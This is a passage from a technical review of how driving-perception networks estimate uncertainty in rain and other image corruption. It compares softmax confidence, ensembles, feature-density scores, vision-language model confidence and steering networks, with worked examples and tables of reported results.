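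Rain haze also moves an image in a different direction. In the formula for rain given earlier, the hazy image is the clear one multiplied by *L*, a number below 1, plus scattered daylight *A*. If the image stays within one linear region, the gap between two logits becomes

$$L\,(v \cdot x) + v \cdot A + c ,$$

where *v* is the difference between the two classes' rows of *V*, and *c* is the difference between their constants. Suppose the network responds only to contrast, so that an even haze adds nothing, and *c* is zero. Every gap then shrinks by the factor *L*. For a car 100 m away with clear-weather logits of 6, 2 and 1, the values of *L* reported earlier give:

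| Rainfall | Light that reaches the camera | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.98 |
| 5 mm an hour | 91% | 0.96 |
| 50 mm an hour | 65% | 0.90 |
| 200 mm an hour | 34% | 0.70 |

Ordinary rain hardly changes confidence in this calculation, and even a cloudburst leaves it at 0.70. The figures are only illustrative, because a real network crosses from one linear region to another and real rain also adds streaks, drops and wet ground. Some networks apply layer normalisation, which rescales features to a standard size and so cancels a uniform fade.

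Not every classifier stays confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from the input's distance to each training example, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every training example. With three classes, a distance scale of 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every probability is within 0.05 of one third for inputs more than about 2.1 from all training examples. The next section covers scores based on distance in a deep network's features, which build on a similar idea.

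Hein and colleagues proposed training ordinary networks with extra noise images, on which the network has to give every class the same probability. They trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs, and tested on noise and other image collections. A rainy street looks much more like a clear one than like noise, so their experiments don't show whether this training would raise uncertainty in rain.

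### Reverting to a constant prediction

A second theory predicts that confidence usually falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input, which for an ordinary classifier is the share of each class in the training labels.

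Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text, using eight datasets and three training objectives. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The classifier's average output runs from 0.5, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1. The higher this value, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant. The test sets included sketches of familiar objects and the small, artificially damaged photographs of CIFAR-10-C, but no driving images.

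Kang and colleagues explain the tendency by the directions in which features point. Each layer's weights respond strongly to directions that were common in training and weakly to others. Suppose a layer uses only the first of two features, and a clear image gives the values 4 and 1. About 94% of the squared length lies in the direction the layer uses. If a damaged image gives 2 and 3.6, the total length is almost the same, but that share drops to 24%, and the layer passes on half as strong a signal. In the small networks they examined, such losses accumulated in the later layers. The remaining signal came largely from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, which together produced roughly the class shares.

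The two theories don't contradict each other. Hein and colleagues' proof requires inputs whose magnitude can grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues analysed inputs of limited magnitude, such as images. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also assumes two classes, a simplified ReLU network and training in infinitely small steps, so it gives no guarantee for a large segmentation network.

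Rain fits the broader conditions fairly well, because images have many pixels and the correct label for a scene usually stays the same. It fits the mechanism only in part, because haze and blur plausibly weaken familiar features, but a headlight reflected in a puddle may activate the same features as a real one. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, did not show the reversion. Reflections aren't adversarial, but they can also push features in a direction that the network has learned to associate with confident predictions.

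Even complete reversion can leave confidence high when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose 80% of the objects in a training set are cars, 15% are pedestrians and 5% are buses. A network that has fully reverted labels every object as a car with a confidence of 0.80, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.7 does not go off. If rainy streets have the same mix of objects, the network is right 80% of the time and its calibration error is zero, yet it misses every pedestrian. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant output is a cautious decision, which is easier to do for steering and risk models.

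Results on driving images give mixed support to reversion. Diet and colleagues' classifiers, whose training included some rain, became much less confident under rain filters. Franchi and colleagues' DeepLabv3+, trained only on normal weather, was badly calibrated in severe simulated weather, almost certainly because its confidence remained far too high. Neither experiment measured whether features faded, so they test what reversion predicts about confidence but not its explanation.

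### Averaging over plausible networks

Exact Bayesian model averaging would average the predictions of every setting of the weights that fits the training data, counting each according to its plausibility, instead of using a single network. Dropout and ensembles are rough approximations of this. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) warns that the averaging itself can be harmful when the inputs change.

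For example, suppose a head has one feature that responds to water drops and is zero in every clear-weather training image. The feature's weight never affects the training error, so the training data give no information about its value. The weight's distribution stays the one the engineer assumed before training, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose the correct class's score leads that of a single rival by 3 on a clear image, which gives a probability of 0.95. In rain the unused feature takes the value 3, and the lead varies around 3 across the plausible networks, with a standard deviation of 3. The averaged probability falls to about 0.80, and 16% of the plausible networks predict the rival instead. An ordinary network trained with weight decay, which pulls unneeded weights towards zero, doesn't use the feature, so its probability stays at 0.95.

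The average is better than the single network when the raindrop covers a pedestrian, because the extra doubt is useful there, but over empty sky it adds noise to a correct prediction. The amount of doubt would be the same in both cases because it comes from the assumption made before training.

This argument applies only if rain activates some pattern that stayed constant across the clear training images. Features that respond to drops on the lens may meet this condition, as may pixels that show the car's own bonnet. But most pixels in a driving video keep changing, so rain probably meets the condition only in part.

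The example also suggests why ensembles might fail to detect rain. If weight decay pulls the unused weight to zero in every network, the drops don't affect any network's prediction, and the predictions agree. Without weight decay, each network would keep its random starting value for that weight, and the predictions would differ. A training setting that makes no difference on clear images can therefore change how the networks behave on an unfamiliar pattern. This is a deduction from a tiny model, and the driving experiments described earlier did not test it.

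### How detection changes with severity

Systematic tests of uncertainty under increasing shift largely began with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), which compared several methods as the data moved further from the training conditions. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both declined, and ensembles held up best. The paper established the practice of plotting results against the severity of the shift instead of reporting a single score.

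*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It tested whether an uncertainty score could separate the normal test images from copies with one of 19 artificial corruptions at one of five severities. CIFAR-10 is not a driving dataset, and the results average over all 19 corruptions.

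The table shows the reported area under the precision-recall curve for three of the methods, multiplied by 100. The area is high when a score can select most of a group without including many images from outside it. Random scores give an area equal to the group's share of the images, which would be 50 if the test used equal numbers of clean and corrupted images.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
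|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Evidential deep learning | 54.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| Ni and colleagues' method | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

Detection improved steadily with severity, but at the mildest level no method was much better than guessing, if 50 is the right baseline. The new method beat softmax by 4.7 points at the strongest level and only 2.4 at the mildest. Weak detection would be less of a problem if mild corruption does little harm to accuracy, but the table doesn't include the errors at each level, which are needed to check this.

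Evidential deep learning and Ni and colleagues' method both replace class probabilities with an amount of evidence for each class, but a degraded image can still produce false evidence. In Ni and colleagues' version, the evidence for a class with logit *z* is $1 + \ln(1 + e^z)$, and the score used to detect corruption is 1 minus the top class's share of the total. The logits 6, 2 and 1 give a score of 0.44. Halving them raises it to 0.51, but changing them to 7, 1 and 1 lowers it to 0.37. A network trained this way would learn different logits, but the same kinds of changes would move the score in the same directions.

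A steadily rising average also doesn't guarantee that uncertainty rises steadily for each image. Reflections might make the model uncertain about some images at severity 2 but confidently wrong about them at severity 5. Uncertainty on those images would rise and then fall, while the average kept rising because the model became less certain about other images as they faded. Checking whether uncertainty rises with the rain in a particular scene requires scoring that scene at every severity level.

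### Damaged images and unfamiliar objects

Confidence responds more to visible damage than to a clear picture of something new. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) compared the two when they reduced accuracy equally. The study trained networks to recognise broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from training. In the paper's example, a network learns "vehicle" from airplanes and cars, then sees a clear picture of a ship, for which "vehicle" is still the correct label.

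For the comparison, they applied 15 standard corruptions at five strengths to images of the familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they estimated how much confidence the network had lost when its accuracy had fallen as far as it did on unfamiliar subtypes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in percentage points.

| Image collection | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost, corruption | Confidence lost, unfamiliar subtypes |
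|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| BREEDS, living things | 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| BREEDS, objects | 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, plants and animals | 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 28 | 17.3 | 9.9 |

The network's confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on corrupted images and 9.9 points on unfamiliar subtypes. Accuracy fell by about 28 points in both cases, so even under visible corruption, confidence fell only about 60% as much as accuracy.

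Driving images show a similar difference. Diet and colleagues' single network was less well calibrated on unusual-looking members of familiar classes than under the heavy-rain filter. In heavy rain, its confidence fell at least 80% as much as its accuracy did, a closer match than in Su and colleagues' corruption test. This may be because the network's training data included rain and snow.

Rain can both degrade images and introduce unfamiliar subtypes. A wet windscreen degrades the image of a familiar-looking pedestrian, while a cyclist in a poncho, seen sharply between two sweeps of the wipers, may be an unfamiliar subtype. Su and colleagues' results suggest that the network would be more likely to remain overconfident about the cyclist, though they did not test road users in rain.

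Confidence also separated the networks' errors from their correct predictions less well on unfamiliar subtypes. The error AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on ImageNet, the two BREEDS collections and CIFAR-100 (a set of small photographs), but by 0.05 on iNaturalist. Confidence was also a weak detector of unfamiliar subtypes. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, it flagged 12–16% of unfamiliar ones on ImageNet and the two BREEDS collections, and 6% on iNaturalist. Training only on broad categories can give different subtypes similar internal representations, a form of feature collapse that also affects distance-based scores.

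In a test on the ImageNet categories, starting from pretrained weights helped confidence fall further on unfamiliar subtypes, while the loss of accuracy hardly changed. Confidence fell by 14.5 points in a network that kept its pretrained feature layers and by 11.2 points in one trained from scratch. The pretrained network's confidence also responded more similarly to corruption and to unfamiliar subtypes. Driving networks often start from pretrained weights, as Cygert and colleagues' and Landgraf and colleagues' did, so the gap between the two kinds of shift may be smaller for them than the table suggests.

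### Testing whether a prediction survives small changes

An engineer who doubts the reported confidence can alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) examined such checks by applying six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation, blur and noise. They recorded how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence varied.

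Their central result limits what the check can add. Call the lead of the top logit over the runner-up the margin γ, and let Δ be the change in the logits when the image changes. The label can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert .$$

With logits of 6, 2 and 1, the margin is 4, so only a change of size 2.8 or more can change the predicted label. The faded logits 3, 1 and 0.5 have a margin of 2, which lowers the threshold to 1.4. The falsely strengthened logits 7, 1 and 1 have a margin of 6, which raises it to 4.2. Strong false evidence therefore tends to make a wrong label stable as well as confident. The check helps only if wrong predictions move more than correct ones with the same margin.

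On clean images, among predictions with similar margins, the size of the logit change identified mistakes with an error AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. The full consistency score did worse than ordinary softmax confidence in every model family Kalita and Singh tested, even though it needed 8 to 15 times the computation for the convolutional networks with frozen feature layers.

Consistency added information on noisy CIFAR-10 images, where softmax was overconfident. But the benefit did not carry over to types of corruption that Kalita and Singh had not used to fit the combined score. They also did not test driving images, so a consistency check that works for sensor noise could fail for wet roads.

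### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about an image, and their uncertainty can fail in additional ways. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of these models on 849 multiple-choice questions. They showed each image clean and with each of 19 corruptions at five strengths, for 80,655 corrupted versions in total. Weather was one of the five corruption families.

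For each question, Sui and colleagues turned the model's scores for the answer options into probabilities and compared them before and after corruption. They measured entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 and the gap between the model's confidence and the result, scored as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% confident in a wrong answer has a gap of 0.9.

| Answer before and after corruption | Share of cases | Change in entropy | Change in gap |
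|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then correct | 39.9% | +0.029 | +0.019 |
| Correct, then wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 | +0.679 |
| Wrong, then correct | 4.8% | +0.012 | −0.516 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 | −0.006 |

Average entropy rose in all four groups, and rose most when corruption turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Across all cases, it rose by only about 0.03, while accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points.

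The second row of the table contains the most serious failures. If a model had confidence *c* in its original correct answer and *c′* in its later wrong one, the gap changed from 1 − *c* to *c′*. The average change was 0.679, so *c* + *c′* averaged 1.679. Since *c* can't exceed 1, average confidence in the new wrong answers was at least 0.679.

In some cases, the wrong answer also had lower entropy than the original correct one. Sui and colleagues identify this as a distinct pattern and give an example from Gemma3. The failure is real, but it is not the average response to corruption. The question set favours images whose answers change easily and has a smaller share of driving-related questions than the original pool, so the percentages do not estimate how often a driving system would fail.

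A vision-language model can also state its confidence in words, and this stated confidence may have little to do with the model's internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in two small models, using 100 food photographs with six kinds of simulated damage at three strengths. It measured internal confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer.

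One of the models, Qwen2-VL, had an average stated confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In severe low light, its accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, about chance level for four options, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely produced a usable confidence figure, and its accuracy in severe low light fell from 97% to 42%.

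Internal confidence appeared to identify mistakes much better than stated confidence. On clean photographs, its error AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence, but both values depend on one image, because 99% accuracy on 100 photographs means a single mistake. Strong motion blur, with about seven mistakes, is a somewhat better test, and the values there were 0.96 and 0.57. In severe low light, with about 78 mistakes, internal confidence reached only 0.62, which Ferdous could not distinguish from chance.

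Temperature scaling made calibration worse on low-light images. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on clean photographs, where the model was almost always right but its confidence was only about 0.90, so the correction raised its confidence to nearly 0.99. On low-light images, the same correction raises a confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98, although only 22% of the answers were right. The calibration error there rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

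Ferdous's experiment is small and includes neither driving images nor rain. The drop in accuracy came from darkness and noise, which resemble rain at night more than rain by day. The experiment still gives a clear reason not to use such a model's stated confidence to detect bad weather. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the image reaches the model, because neither form of confidence gave a reliable warning when the photographs were darkest.

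## Scores that measure distance from the training data

The scores described so far all come from a network's predictions, so they stay low when the network makes a confident prediction on a degraded image. A feature density score instead measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images.

### From features to a distance

An engineer can build the score after training, without any rainy images:

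1. Run the training images through the network and record the features at an inner layer, usually the last one before the classification head.
2. Fit a statistical model to these features, often with one cluster per class.
3. Run a new image through the network and compute how likely its features are under that model. The lower the likelihood, the higher the uncertainty.

The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance. Each class *c* has a mean feature vector $\mu_c$, and all classes share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a feature vector *z* from the nearest class is

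$$D^2(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c) .$$

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An image that differs from the mean by 2 on the first feature alone has a distance of 1, while one that differs by 0.5 on the second alone has a distance of 5, because clear images almost never vary that much on that feature.

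A Gaussian mixture gives each cluster *k* its own covariance $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$:

$$p(z) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k) .$$

The uncertainty score is −log *p*(*z*). With a single cluster, this equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so both scores rank images in the same order. A segmentation network has a feature vector for each location in the image, so the engineer also gets a map of scores across the image.

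A shift can change the features without changing the logits. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits depend only on the part of the feature vector that lines up with the head's weights. In the earlier example, one feature responds to water drops but has a weight of zero, so drops change the features and leave every prediction the same. A density score could still detect them. But if that feature was always zero in clear weather, its variance is zero and Σ has no inverse. The engineer must then add a small constant to the variance, since removing the feature would lose the signal.

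### Feature collapse

A distance score can detect rain only if the network's features differ between rainy and clear images. Training doesn't push a classifier to keep information that doesn't help separate its classes, so it may give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Features that distinguish weather may be even more likely to collapse, because engineers deliberately train networks to ignore weather.

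One remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. It relies on residual layers, which add a correction to their input. If the correction stretches differences by a factor of at most *L*, with *L* below 1, then the layer *f* satisfies

$$(1-L)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert .$$

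The left side of the inequality prevents two different inputs from getting identical features, but the guarantee is weak. With *L* = 0.5 and ten layers, the distance between the features can be as small as about a thousandth of the distance between the inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) found that a limit of 6 worked best for one of its segmentation networks, and at that value the inequality gives no lower bound.

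Distance between images is also a poor measure of weather. Two clear photographs of different streets usually differ in far more pixels than clear and drizzly photographs of the same street.

Another remedy, reconstruction, adds a small decoder during training to rebuild the image from the features. The features must therefore keep some information that classification doesn't need, such as whether the road looks wet. On rotated handwritten digits, Postels and colleagues found that stronger reconstruction went with better error ranking (rank correlation 0.96). They found no clear relationship of this kind for spectral normalisation.

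They compared three methods that use these remedies:

- DDU combines spectral normalisation with one Gaussian per class and takes the likelihood under the best-fitting class.
- MIR combines reconstruction with a Gaussian mixture and takes the total likelihood.
- SNGP uses spectral normalisation but replaces the head with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose output variance σ² grows with distance from the training data.

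SNGP shrinks the logits, typically by dividing them by $\sqrt{1+\lambda\sigma^2}$. With λ = 25, the value used for segmentation, a class whose logit is 4 higher than that of the only other class gets a probability of 0.98 when σ² is zero and 0.78 when σ² is 0.36. The divisor acts like a temperature that rises as the input becomes less familiar. SNGP therefore still bases its score on the prediction, unlike DDU and MIR.

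All three methods need only one pass through the network. On small images, a plain network took 0.36 milliseconds per image, the three methods took between 0.44 and 0.55, and ten dropout passes took 5.17.

### A few rainy features among many

Even if rain changes some features, a distance computed over all of them can detect it poorly, because random variation in the unaffected features adds up. Suppose every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 on clear images, and rain shifts just one of them by 3. A distance based on that feature alone has a shift AUROC of 0.97, but the AUROC falls to about 0.76 with 32 features and about 0.61 with 256.

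Li and colleagues measured this effect on four networks trained on ImageNet. When they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose the best directions without knowing which kind of unfamiliar images to expect. The tests used unfamiliar objects and textures and did not include changes in weather.

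Postels and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce MIR's 1,024 features to 32 before fitting the mixture. This method keeps the directions in which the training images vary most. The reduction makes fitting easier, but it can discard a direction that hardly varies in clear weather and changes a lot in rain.

### A sinking sun and strengthening rain

Postels and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to change the weather while keeping the street and traffic fixed. They trained segmentation networks on midday scenes from four simulated towns, with 32 drives of 500 frames in each. For testing, they repeated the same routes with the same objects while the sun sank from overhead to 5° below the horizon, or while rain strengthened in four steps. The rain mainly changed the clouds, the wetness of the ground and its reflections. They also tested networks on Cityscapes images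 with the Common Corruptions filters.

The table gives their averages over five training runs. The ranking score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, the same scale as de Jorge and colleagues' measure of error detection.

| Method | Error AUROC, CARLA | Ranking score, CARLA | Error AUROC, corrupted Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.854 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| Dropout | 0.843 | 0.730 | 0.846 |
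| Ensemble | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.835 |
| SNGP | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.833 |
| MIR | 0.744 | 0.619 | 0.729 |
| DDU | 0.467 | −0.038 | 0.731 |

The two density scores, MIR and DDU, were much worse than softmax entropy at ranking errors. On CARLA, DDU was worse than chance, with wrong pixels tending to get slightly lower uncertainty than correct ones. Differences in accuracy don't explain the gap, because all the networks had an mIoU between 41% and 43% at midday.

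In tests by Postels and colleagues, SNGP beat softmax entropy on corrupted Cityscapes but was marginally worse on both measures on CARLA. The CARLA results don't support their conclusion that SNGP was the only one of the three methods that consistently beat softmax entropy.

The CARLA figures, including DDU's 0.467, combine the effects of sun and rain. The supplement plots rain separately, but only as curves without numbers. According to its text, the density methods ranked errors worse across severities. The test had 36 sun positions but only four rain strengths, and the images changed sharply around dusk, so darkness may account for much of DDU's failure.

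In one dusk scene, with the sun 5° below the horizon, every network shown labelled the sky as a building. The softmax network was the most confident in this mistake, while dropout, SNGP and MIR gave higher uncertainty. So a distance score can flag a confident mistake that softmax misses, even if it ranks errors worse on average.

### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

A score can be good at detecting rain and bad at detecting mistakes because unfamiliar features and wrong labels may occur in different parts of the same image. Suppose a clear image has an uncertainty score of 1 at every pixel. In rain, the image divides into three parts:

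| Part of the rainy image | Share of pixels | Label | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny wet asphalt | 30% | Right | 5 |
| Puddle reflecting a building, labelled as building | 10% | Wrong | 1 |
| Everything else | 60% | Right | 1 |

The average score rises from 1 to 2.2, so the rain is easy to detect. But the misclassified pixels have familiar features because the reflection looks like a building. They tie with two thirds of the correct pixels and score below the other third, so the error AUROC is 0.33. Something similar may have happened to DDU at dusk, if the dark sky had features like those of buildings.

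Postels and colleagues give a related explanation, that features carry information about whether a prediction is right but also a lot of unrelated information. They also point out that density methods use a single set of weights and so do not capture uncertainty about the weights.

DCU, a method that first trains the network to tell individual images apart and then fits a mixture, was better than dropout at detecting images from a different dataset but worse at detecting errors on corrupted images. It separated small CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.992, against 0.885 for dropout. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.794, against 0.866 for dropout.

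The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, which was designed to use two scores, because Postels and colleagues tested only the density. In DDU, low density is a warning not to trust the prediction, and where density is high, softmax entropy shows which predictions are ambiguous. Their results show that density can't replace softmax entropy for ranking errors, but combining the two might still help.

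### A map of occupied space

In *OCCUQ*, Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) applied DDU's approach to a network that turns images from six cameras into a three-dimensional map. The map divides the space around the car into 640,000 half-metre cubes and labels each one as empty or as one of 16 classes. They replaced the network's final layers with a small spectrally normalised block and fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of individual cubes.

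They trained on nuScenes and tested on five camera corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and missing cameras, at three severities each. They did not name rain among the corruptions. The table shows how well each method's average uncertainty separated corrupted from clean scenes, and the computing resources each method used.

| Method | Shift AUROC, whole scene | Shift AUROC, front camera only | Time | Memory |
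|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Dropout, five passes | 0.63 | 0.51 | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Ensemble of five | 0.70 | 0.55 | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
| Feature density | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

Feature density was the best shift detector and added little to the running time. In the strongest snow, it separated corrupted from clean scenes almost completely. When only the front camera was corrupted, no method did much better than chance, which is worrying because a water drop or dirt often affects just one lens.

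The 0.80 figure is probably a little optimistic, because Heidrich and colleagues tried four designs for the final block and kept the one that detected the corruptions best. The other three scored between 0.67 and 0.77, and the lowest of these was below the ensemble's score.

They also used the density to set a temperature for each scene. (The printed formula would give a scene of average uncertainty a temperature of zero, so it probably lacks a term.) On corrupted scenes this cut the ECE from 0.035 with a fixed temperature to 0.017, about the same as an ensemble with the same correction. This is a bigger improvement than Beemelmanns and colleagues got from a density signal in their object detector. The study didn't test how well density ranks individual errors.

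These results don't carry over directly to rain, because the team fitted the density model to nuScenes with its rainy frames included.

### Features from large pretrained networks

The features can come from a network other than the one that drives the car. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took them from networks pretrained on very large image collections, such as CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions. They fitted density models to the features of Cityscapes training images, adding clear ACDC images for the tests on ACDC. One of the models was a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from the features to a bell curve. It can fit distributions that a mixture of Gaussians fits poorly.

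The table gives the share of bad-weather images that the flow missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%, for four of the eight networks in the main comparison.

| Source of features | Simulated drops on the lens | Real rain (ACDC) | Real snow (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet) | 4% | 22% | 3% |
| Grounding DINO (larger version) | 0% | 35% | 4% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0% | 58% | 34% |
| DINOv2 (largest version) | 35% | 58% | 28% |

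All eight networks missed more real rain than real snow. Keser and colleagues attribute the gap between simulated and real rain to drops on the lens, which are obvious in the simulated images. The ACDC images show rain only in the surroundings. Near-perfect results on simulated drops are therefore a poor guide to ordinary wet roads. The windscreen in ACDC's bad-weather images may also have helped the monitor, so the true miss rates could be higher.

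DINOv2's poor result fits the earlier argument that robustness makes weather shift harder to detect. Landgraf and colleagues' networks, which started from DINOv2, held up fairly well in simulated rain.

Keser and colleagues also tested scores from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Its softmax entropy had a shift AUROC of 0.70 on the simulated drops. The distance to the nearest training images in the network's own features scored only 0.42, so images with drops tended to lie closer to the training data than clear ones did. Feature collapse could explain this, but the study didn't examine the cause. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, combined with a Gaussian mixture, reached 0.94, so detecting this kind of rain doesn't require a very large pretraining dataset.

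Assuming that features form Gaussian clusters can also make detection worse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier tried to detect dirt on fisheye cameras. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.769, while a score based on how much the inner features varied over 32 dropout passes reached 0.946. They suspected the Gaussian assumption caused the Mahalanobis distance's lower result. The experiment used only 120 test images, and both detectors had learned from examples of dirty lenses, which a monitor for unexpected conditions wouldn't have.

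### The case for density as a shift detector

Defenders of density scores can accept the CARLA results and still argue for using the scores in a car, because a density score can show that the images have changed even when every prediction is confident. The system can then raise the temperature, as Heidrich and colleagues did, or drive more cautiously, and use softmax entropy to identify the doubtful pixels.

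Familiarity is also somewhat related to accuracy when whole images are compared. Keser and colleagues ranked images of Indian streets by density and kept only the most familiar quarter. A network trained on Cityscapes reached an mIoU of 49.4% on that quarter, compared with 43.6% on all the images. The gain is modest, and the shift was mostly geographic.

The wiper sensor is a strong alternative to a density score for detecting rain. The score is more useful for conditions the sensor can't detect, such as a road still wet after the rain has stopped, or dirt on a camera outside the area the wipers clean.

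Like Franchi and colleagues' ensembles, density scores become worse at finding unfamiliar objects in bad weather. Shoeb and colleagues compared methods for finding obstacles on the road by the area under the precision-recall curve. In images taken under the same conditions as Cityscapes, a feature density method scored 61.7% and softmax confidence scored 30.1%. On a benchmark that includes night and snow, the density method scored 0.8% and softmax confidence scored 15.7%. A car that uses density to detect the weather would therefore need a separate method to find obstacles.

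## Steering, trajectory and collision-risk models in rain

Some driving networks output a steering angle, a path or a probability of collision instead of labels for pixels or objects. These outputs control the car more directly than labels do, so an undetected mistake in rain can be more dangerous. These networks also produce fewer outputs from which to estimate uncertainty.

### Outputs without class probabilities

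A steering network that outputs a single angle has no class probabilities from which to compute entropy. As with box coordinates, engineers can use the spread of repeated predictions as the uncertainty score. They can instead turn steering into classification by dividing the range of angles into bins and training the network to choose one.

The spread of steering angles across dropout passes can reveal disagreement between the passes, but not an error they all share. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and five of ten passes predict 10° to the left and the other five predict 10° to the right. The average is straight ahead, into the obstacle, but the standard deviation of 10° shows that the passes disagree. If the car instead reaches a wet bend that needs 10° to the right and all ten passes predict about 0°, it leaves the road even though the standard deviation is close to zero.

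A steering network could plausibly fail on a wet bend, because a network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average training angle when it can't use the image. On most roads that average is close to straight ahead.

A trajectory model predicts where other road users will go, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The spread of these paths mostly reflects uncertainty about what a driver will do. A car waiting at a junction may be equally likely to turn left or right even in perfect visibility, so a wide spread is not a sign of unfamiliar weather.

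A collision-risk model outputs a single probability of a crash. The entropy of this probability is highest at 50%, which is already an emergency, and close to zero when the predicted risk is very low. Low entropy therefore usually accompanies a prediction that the road is safe.

### Steering networks in driving simulators

The early experiments used small networks and simple simulators, so they are mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) trained two versions of PilotNet, a steering network from NVIDIA, using 24,496 images from the Udacity driving simulator, with a fifth held back for testing. One version output a steering angle, and the other classified it into one of 200 bins, each a quarter of a degree wide. Both used 128 dropout passes per image.

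The researchers drew the predicted direction on 200 test images and judged by eye whether it would keep the car on the road for about three seconds. For the version that output an angle, the variance across passes separated unsafe predictions from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.64. For the version with bins, mutual information, the disagreement measure described earlier, reached 0.77. Binning seems to give a more useful score, although the two versions made different mistakes and the test was small.

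They then let the car drive until it crashed, without changing the weather. Mutual information typically peaked about one to five seconds before the crash. A threshold chosen for warnings three seconds ahead caught 73% of crashes but also flagged 28% of normal driving, or about 100 frames per minute at the simulator's six frames per second. The researchers chose the threshold from the same recordings they used to evaluate it, so it would probably perform worse on new drives.

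In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained steering networks in the CARLA simulator only on images from a clear day at noon. They compared dropout with variational inference, which fits a normal distribution to each weight, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of weights. All three methods approximate Bayesian averaging.

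To measure safety, they repeatedly simulated a car taking the first exit of a roundabout and counted the runs in which it stayed within set boundaries. The number of runs *n* needed for an error of at most θ, with a probability γ of exceeding it, is

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma} .$$

For an error of 0.05 with 95% certainty, this gives 738 runs.

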